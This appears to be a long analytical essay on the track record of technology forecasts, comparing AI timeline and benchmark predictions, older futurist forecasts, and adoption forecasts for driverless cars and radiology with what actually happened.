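Dates from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, come closest to swinging. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems build ever smarter successors. The median date of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept the scenario in 2027 because he still considered 2027 the most likely single year.

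| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion: 2027 |
| April 2025 | The same median: 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | AI that codes autonomously: early 2030s; superintelligence: 2034 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the project's forecasters: superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

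The milestones differ, so the rows do not form an exact series. The project defines a superhuman AI researcher as, roughly, one good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Superintelligence is a much more advanced milestone, an AI that is better than the best humans at nearly all mental work.

The first shift was smaller than newspapers made it look. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's earlier model, partly because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before then. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the new early-2030s date with 2027. But a summary of the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out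 that 2027 was a most likely year, while the new dates were medians. Suppose someone gives AI a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029. A reporter who compares the two will find a two-year delay even though the forecast has not changed.

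In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described the project's dates as only slightly earlier than before. On 5 November, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in a report that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

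Forecasters have good reason to revise a model after an event that was so unlikely under it, provided that the measurement is right. The measurement is hard to check here. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But several relied on the METR estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

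Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before he changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also distrusts informal polls in which staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would trade for current AI over an older model, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. He adds that automating AI research would not by itself prove that superintelligence was close, because progress in other fields may need data that AI companies cannot easily collect.

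These objections considerably weaken the case for 2027, especially for superintelligence. Tadepalli also finds people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", as if they responded more to evidence of fast progress than of delay. That may be true of the wider community, but a year earlier the AI Futures Project had pushed back its own dates.

### Overshoot or slow correction

If forecasts followed the hype cycle, expected dates would move too close and then retreat. In the researcher surveys, each median has so far been earlier than the one before, which looks more like people reacting too slowly and then catching up. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly interprets the changes of November 2026 as corrections that people should have made months before, though he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress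 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most groups of forecasters had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months, which also suggests slow reactions.

However, five surveys in eight years could easily miss a swing that lasted two years, and the newest answers date from before the excitement of 2026. A poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 is more recent but much weaker evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. These results cannot extend the survey series because the poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

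The Metaculus date moved later while models improved, which doesn't fit a forecast driven by hype, and the expert panel is too new to show a cycle. Only the AI Futures Project's dates moved later and then earlier again. They moved later during a year when the press talked of an AI winter, as the hype model would predict, but moved earlier in 2026 while Gartner placed AI in the trough. The project also gave specific reasons for its changes, which outsiders can partly check. If its dates move later again without a slowdown in measured capabilities, overreaction will become the more likely explanation.

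## Comparing forecasts of earlier technologies with outcomes

It is too early to say which predicted dates for advanced AI were right, but many forecasts of older technologies can now be checked. Researchers and bloggers have reviewed collections of these forecasts, and the share they judged correct ranges from 3 to 89 per cent, partly because they used very different criteria for success.

### How to mark an old forecast

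A fair review of forecasts, like a test of the hype curve, starts with a complete list that someone drew up before anyone could know the outcomes. In *Futurist predictions*, the blogger Dan Luu gives the example of someone who gets 20 of 500 predictions right, a success rate of 4 per cent, but can still advertise 20 successes.

Reviewers should set their scoring rules before they look up outcomes. Suppose someone wrote in 2000 that drones would deliver parcels by 2020. The forecast was right if it required only one working service, but wrong if it required a tenth of households to use one. The rules also have to cover timing. A reviewer could accept an event that happened at any time before 2020, or only one that happened within a few years of that date.

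Vague forecasts should be counted separately. If 30 forecasts out of 100 are right, 30 are wrong and 40 are too vague to judge, the success rate is 50 per cent if the vague ones are excluded, 30 per cent if they count as failures and 70 per cent if they count as successes. Having several people judge each forecast independently also helps, because they will often disagree about what an old forecast meant.

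Even carefully graded forecasts reveal little about a forecaster's skill unless readers know how hard they were. Luu notes that the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, but Caplan generally takes the safe side against people with unrealistic opinions. Getting half of a list of bold predictions right could take more foresight. Ideally, a reviewer would know how likely other experts thought each event was at the time, but old lists of forecasts rarely include those estimates.

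### Three reviews of dated forecasts

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate the list. The experts used a scale from 1 for a remarkable success to 5 for an absurd failure, with 3 for something that had not happened yet, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. Kahn and Wiener were right about business computers and satellite television, but wrong about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

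Averaging the ratings can give odd results. If four experts rate a forecast 1 and the other four rate it 3, it averages 2 and passes, although half the panel thinks it hasn't come true. If five rate it 1 and three rate it 4, it averages 2.125 and fails, although most of the panel thinks it has come true.

Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen. If they gave each one a 90 per cent chance and 45 happened, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. Although they said the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, they gave odds for a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Those odds went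 as high as 83 per cent, so they must have thought the main list more likely than that.

Military forecasters appear to have done much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. They left out statements too vague to assess. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields, usually as 0 or 1 but sometimes in between. A forecast counted as true if a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. The average score was 0.76.

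The success rate depends on what counts as a success. Of the 81 forecasts, 59 (73 per cent) scored above 0.5, and 66 (81 per cent) scored at least 0.5. Kott and Perconti also counted 72 (89 per cent) as correct because they had pointed to promising research that was still under way. This test is much easier, since a forecast can pass even if the weapon never works.

The list may make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. It includes one forecast that electromagnetic guns would operate on aircraft and another that they would not be available on aircraft or ground vehicles, so at least one was almost bound to be right. Some of the forecasters served in or advised the armed forces, which decide what weapons to pay for, so their forecasts may have helped bring the weapons about. On the other hand, Kott and Perconti published their results in 2018, and a few of the forecasts they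 counted as failures could still have come true by 2020.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reviewed forecasts from government documents and other sources. A forecast passed if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 passed if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39 per cent of the forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 per cent of the longer ones.

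The 14 per cent and the 76 per cent are compatible because the two reviews defined success differently. Kott and Perconti checked whether a predicted technology existed by the deadline, while Fye and colleagues checked whether it arrived close to the predicted date. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that a weapon would be ready in 2020. If it was ready in 2005, the forecast passes Kott and Perconti's test but fails the one that Fye and colleagues used, which accepts only 2014 to 2026. If it was ready in 2024, the forecast fails the first test and passes the second.

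Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, searched for systematic reviews of long-range forecasts. It found only a few, including these three, and concluded that they shared many limitations.

### The dispute over futurists' records

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky asked whether past futurists had done so badly that nobody should try to predict the distant future. He had a stake in the answer, as he was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and was arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. He chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

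Arb Research collected about a third of the writers' non-fiction, extracted the predictions and had contractors grade them. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The table shows the predictions with horizons of at least 30 years. The last column gives the success rate if every unclear case is counted as a failure.

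| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear or near miss | Success rate without unclear cases | Success rate with unclear cases as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and he called their combined record "fine". He said he had no benchmark and was relying on how difficult the predictions seemed. Arb also tried to rate difficulty. Asimov got 10 of his 21 clearly marked difficult predictions right, while Heinlein got 1 of 17.

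Luu judged a different group much more harshly. He scored the predictions of futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists strictly as written. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for predicting ever faster technological progress, got 4 out of 59 right, or 7 per cent. Patrick Dixon got 10 per cent right and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Most of the others made predictions too vague or too distant to score.

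Luu argues that Karnofsky's rules were too generous, partly because Karnofsky ignored near misses, which Luu counts as misses. This makes some difference, but the three writers still did far better than Luu's futurists even if every unclear case is counted as a failure.

Luu's more serious objection is to predictions that Arb marked as right. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less exciting, and another was that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity. Neither could have turned out false, so Luu would not have scored them. He would also have left out predictions that an existing trend would continue, such as pollution becoming more apparent. These are good reasons to distrust Arb's success rates. But nobody has marked both groups of forecasters under both sets of rules, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the marking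 and how much from the forecasters.

Luu's scores for the programmer Steve Yegge suggest that a forecaster's success rate can depend heavily on the scoring rules. Yegge made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9 (50 per cent) for the predictions as written, but between 7 and 8 (78 to 89 per cent) if a prediction only had to be right in its general direction.

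Kurzweil is the only person both Karnofsky and Luu discuss, and his 1999 predictions about 2019 did badly by either man's count. Volunteers had marked the predictions on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky reported that 52 per cent were false, and that those marked false or weakly false outnumbered those marked true or weakly true by almost three to one. Luu found that these percentages counted individual votes rather than predictions. When he averaged the votes on each of the 105 predictions, three came out as true, 32 as false and the rest in between. Averaging pulls disputed predictions towards the middle, so Luu's method itself makes clear successes rarer.

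Kurzweil's supporters claim that 86 per cent of his predictions were accurate. They count 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two.

Reviewers may also disagree when they use the same rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score predictions from one of Asimov's articles on Arb's three-point scale. The model agreed with Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both had scored. Its scores were generally harsher than Arb's, and Spicer had already adjusted his instructions to bring them closer. Without that adjustment, the two might have agreed less often.

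Karnofsky's evidence shows that predictions 30 years ahead aren't always worthless, since Asimov got some detailed and surprising things right. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on telephone screens. But the evidence doesn't support trusting a typical futurist. Someone who has to act on a prediction exactly as written should give more weight to Luu's strict grading.

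### Nuclear power, solar power and gene therapy

Unlike success rates, three well-known cases show how far wrong the forecasts were and in which direction. But the cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show which kind of mistake is most common.

Forecasters greatly overestimated the growth of nuclear power in the United States. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country ended up with just over 100. Part of the error came from overestimating demand for electricity. Americans had been doubling their use about every ten years, and at that rate they would have used six times as much in 2000 as in 1974. They actually used about twice as much. Power companies also underestimated costs. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times what the companies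 had projected.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power, underestimating how fast its cost would fall. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues compared actual solar costs with 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020 from models of energy, the economy and the climate. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and no projection exceeded 6 per cent a year. Costs actually fell by about 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, costs would fall by 23 per cent at the average projected rate and by about 80 per cent at the actual rate.

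In a 2021 paper, Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies, including solar power, with forecasts from simple trend models that used only earlier data. They checked both against costs in 2019. The trend models did better overall, but both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

One of these trends, Wright's law, makes cost depend on total production so far. If *C*₀ is the cost when producers have made *Q*₀ units, the cost after *Q* units is

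*C* = *C*₀ × (*Q* / *Q*₀)^(−*b*)

where *b* sets how fast the cost falls. When *b* is about 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 per cent. Three doublings reduce it to 51 per cent of where it started, and six reduce it to 26 per cent. A forecaster who expects three doublings in a decade and gets six will therefore predict a cost almost twice as high as the real one, even with the right value of *b*. In solar power, subsidies created much of the demand that drove production up, so to predict the cost well, a forecaster also had to predict what governments would do.

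This law does not hold for every technology. American nuclear plants became more expensive as companies built more of them, partly because safety rules changed and construction took longer. A forecaster who used the value of *b* from another industry would have wrongly predicted that costs would fall.

Early hopes for gene therapy failed, but the technology later recovered. Doctors began the first approved trial in 1990. By 1995 there were more than 100 approved trials, but a panel reporting to the US National Institutes of Health found that none had clearly proved the treatment worked, and criticised researchers for overselling their results. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial, and some children in later European trials developed leukaemia. American regulators approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease in December 2017, 27 years after the first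 approved trial began.

A reviewer would probably have called gene therapy a failure in 2005 but would call it a late success today. That verdict still depends on whether the forecast was about capability or adoption. In 2023 regulators approved Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment that can stop the attacks of severe pain caused by sickle-cell disease. But it costs $2.2 million in the United States, and few people with the disease have received it.

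### Testing Amara's law

Amara's law, that people overestimate technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, does not fit these results well. After 33 years, more than half of Kahn and Wiener's innovations had not happened, whereas the law implies that they should have expected too little. The British economist John Kay, looking back at their forecasts, thought that someone writing in 1966 would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, and too little only in electronics. Forecasts of nuclear power were also much too high over roughly 25 years, while forecasts of solar power proved too low within ten years.

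Kurzweil overestimated long-term progress, which Amara's law says people tend to underestimate. Karnofsky reports that about as many of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions were true or weakly true as false or weakly false, but his twenty-year predictions were much too optimistic. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, a review of the ten-year predictions, Stuart Armstrong called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The two sets of predictions covered different events, so this is not a clean comparison of short and long horizons.

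Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This may still be consistent with Amara's law. If short-range forecasts were usually too early and long-range ones too late, as the law predicts, the errors could cancel out in the total.

Lists of predictions also make long-range forecasts look more optimistic than they were, because they leave out inventions that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a far more serious limitation of their study than the problems with marking. For example, Gartner did not put the smartphone on its chart until smartphones were already well established. That was a large underestimate, but it would not lower any of these success rates.

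The law makes most sense for technologies that improve by a constant percentage each year. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years. A forecaster correctly predicts that it will be 32 times higher in ten years, but imagines the increase as a straight line.

| Year | Straight-line forecast | Computing power if it keeps doubling | Computing power if growth stops in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
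| 4 | 13.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 20 | 63 | 1,024 | 32 |

The forecast is too high in year 4 and, if the doubling continues, far too low in year 20, which fits Amara's law. But if growth stops after ten years, the forecast for year 20 is also too high, as many forecasts for transport and nuclear power were. A forecaster who relies on the law is therefore assuming that rapid growth will continue, which is usually the point in dispute.

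### Which forecasts did better

People predicted computing and communications better than other technologies. Albright's panel judged about 80 per cent of those forecasts correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found an average mark of 0.87 for forecasts of military technologies that mainly handle information and 0.65 for forecasts of weapons, vehicles and protection. They calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 4 per cent of the time under a strict pass mark and less than 0.5 per cent under a looser one. They treated the forecasts as independent, although several concern similar systems.

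Albright thinks computing was easier to predict because its capabilities rose and its costs fell steadily, which drew in more people and helped the trend continue. That is plausible, but Fye and colleagues, who also found better forecasts for computers and robots, could not explain the difference from their data. The 80 per cent also comes from a small sample, since Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) divided the 100 forecasts into nine fields, an average of about 11 in each.

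Futurists exaggerated even the steady progress in computing. Luu points out that around 2000, many assumed that all kinds of computer performance would keep doubling every 18 months, even though undergraduate classes were already teaching that the trend was becoming hard to sustain.

Fye and colleagues found that near-term forecasts were more accurate than distant ones. Theirs is the only one of these reviews that compared many forecasts at different horizons under one rule, and it covers only about 20 years because they removed longer forecasts as outliers. A study of mental health care reported 72 per cent accuracy at 30 years, but this was 13 correct predictions out of 18, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 88 per cent. Half of the 18 were predictions that something would not happen, which may have been easier to get right.

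The same problem affects Asimov's best result. Of his difficult technology predictions with a definite date, five were right, one was wrong and four were unclear. Karnofsky's table gives this as 83 per cent, but six clear results are compatible with a true rate from about 44 to 97 per cent, and that range doesn't account for the four unclear predictions.

Experts seem better at predicting whether something will happen than when. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts predicted the most events that eventually took place, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates. An engineer may know that a problem is solvable without knowing when anyone will pay to solve it. So it makes sense to ask experts whether a technology can work, and to use measured trends to estimate when. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology*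 (2026) traces this work to a 2012 study for the US defence department, which also warned against forecasts without testable dates, measures or events.

Luu found that the more accurate predictors knew their subjects in depth, whereas most of the futurists applied a few big ideas to everything. He chose the accurate ones from memory, so this is weak evidence. Expertise and good information did not always lead to accurate forecasts. Microsoft's leaders foresaw much of how the internet would develop in the 1990s, but one of them, Steve Ballmer, later said as chief executive that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

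Forecasters can also go wrong by extending trends too far. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year annually. According to Luu, the actual rise was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it was slowing. Even forecasters who predict a technology's cost correctly may misjudge how people will use it. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would become much cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that households would have many of them.

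## Scoring forecasts of AI capabilities and adoption

Recent AI forecasts are easier to score than Kahn and Wiener's list because many forecasters since 2021 have given dates, exact conditions and probabilities. A common summary is that people underestimate AI's benchmark scores and overestimate how quickly it will be adopted. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, similarly thinks models become impressive at the rate predicted by those who expect advanced AI soon, but useful only at the slower rate predicted by those who expect it later.

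Test scores, product performance and adoption need separate marks, since a driverless car can pass a test and still fail as a product.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They gave probabilities for the whole range of possible scores.

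| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2: recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust version: recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent confidence intervals. AI improved less than the forecasters expected on the altered images, which test reliability more than raw ability.

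The forecast for MATH missed by so much because Google published its Minerva model on 30 June, the day the questions closed. Minerva raised the best score from about 7 to 50.3 per cent. If the questions had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high. But the forecasters had still badly underestimated the chance of such a jump. So had Samotsvety, a group with a good record whom Steinhardt paid about $2,500, which gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50.3 per cent even by 2026.

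Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023 and reported the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result of 69.6 per cent fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41 per cent chance to that score or a lower one. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. He thought the volunteers on Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range given by Hypermind's forecasters, even though he had publicly pointed out that combining two existing methods should already beat their median.

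He also changed his mind about experts, who seemed to have done better than general forecasters this time. A year earlier he had judged them by informal hallway conversations, but now they had written down numbers and could win small prizes.

The contest's rules also had a large effect on the result. Soon after the 2023 deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3 per cent on MATH using a tool that runs code. That score would not have counted even before the deadline, because the rules excluded calculators.

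### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on general questions) forecast threats to humanity. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

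| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four results, so the results are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

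The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. It would have done very poorly on the four AI results, so a tournament with more AI questions could have ranked the methods differently.

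The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk. It had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose risk estimates to trust, but the most accurate forecasters did not agree on how dangerous AI is.

Critics have called Metaculus's record on yes-or-no AI questions "near chance". Metaculus replied that its Brier score of 0.207 was better than a coin flip and that its forecasts beat naive baselines. But if 30 per cent of the events in a set happened, a forecaster who always answered 30 per cent would score 0.21, which is almost the same.

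### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted that year's AI progress in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
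|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning engineering (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
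| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but partly because two errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2 to about 25 per cent. The median before the announcement was about 30 per cent below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10 per cent above it. Forecasters who answered later reacted to a celebrated success and overshot, which fits the hype model, but their median was still closer to the result than the earlier one.

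Revenue forecasts were the least accurate among the questions about money and tests. Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer, and only 58 per cent of the revenue ranges did, compared with 87 per cent for SWE-bench. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, and the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. This explains only some of the error, because even if revenue had tripled from $6.4 billion, as the faster forecasts assumed, it would have reached only $19.2 billion.

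Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its models. They gave a 60 per cent chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose, so the Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50 per cent each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

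The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent on its hard problems in 2026, rising to 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

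A reader pointed out in a comment that the set contained only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that could solve 14 per cent of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 about one time in 20, and testing more models makes such a lucky result more likely. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but five correct answers are weak evidence that AI had made five years of progress in a few weeks.

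Their forecast of METR's 80 per cent time horizon also looked low within weeks. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April, when the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That did not yet prove the forecast wrong, but the record was now only 0.3 hours below it with more than seven months left.

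Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March, her January forecast of the 50 per cent time horizon for the end of 2026 looked clearly too low.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, is the best-documented case of people expecting AI to advance too quickly. The group's later review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, AI would take 20 months to make the progress that the scenario predicts for 13.

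The SWE-bench prediction was one of the least accurate. The team expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario.

The overall score depends on how the team combined its marks. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged the results within each category first, which gave 58 to 66 per cent depending on the method. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

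Some of the scores are uncertain too. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph the team had published, which contained an error. The lower score is fairer to readers, because they saw the graph. The team's prediction of how much AI would speed up AI software research also received a very low score. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the starting level.

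In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 per cent, with a single estimate of about 75 per cent. But the team had removed older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the poor SWE-bench result among them, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean AI had sped up. The team's largest error by then was in predicting how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, although it suspected the poll question was a poor measure of how much people thought about AI.

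### Driverless cars and radiologists

Driverless cars are the usual example of optimism about adoption. Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* reports a Baidu executive's 2015 claim that the company would be selling them in China by 2020. In 2016, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft expected most of its trips to take place in fully autonomous cars within five years. According to AEI's *Your autonomous vehicle ride might take a while*, General Motors promised to mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019, and Ford by 2021. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would probably make such a car in two years. All of these forecasts failed. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) notes that Musk's dates for unsupervised driving have been wrong for about a decade.

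A 2016 forecast that paying passengers would ride without a driver in several American cities by 2026 would have been right, but a forecast that most trips would be driverless would have been very wrong. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Alphabet's Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, and that its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. California has about 39 million people, so that was about one ride for every 26 residents. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the company was expanding in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a week.

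These companies missed their dates because the cars were not good enough, not because customers were slow to accept a finished product. For example, California suspended the licence of General Motors' Cruise division after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) adds that the American robotaxi services still had remote staff who watched the cars and intervened when necessary. People therefore overestimated how well driverless cars would work outside demonstrations and controlled tests, as well as how quickly they would be adopted.

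Sceptics' forecasts of driverless cars also need careful scoring. The roboticist Rodney Brooks publishes dated predictions, many of which say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong if the event happens before that year, but it could be counted as correct even if the event happens decades afterwards. Brooks recognised this and said he might eventually score such predictions as too optimistic.

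Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists combined a forecast of capability with one of adoption. He expected deep learning to outperform radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016, and that they used AI. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

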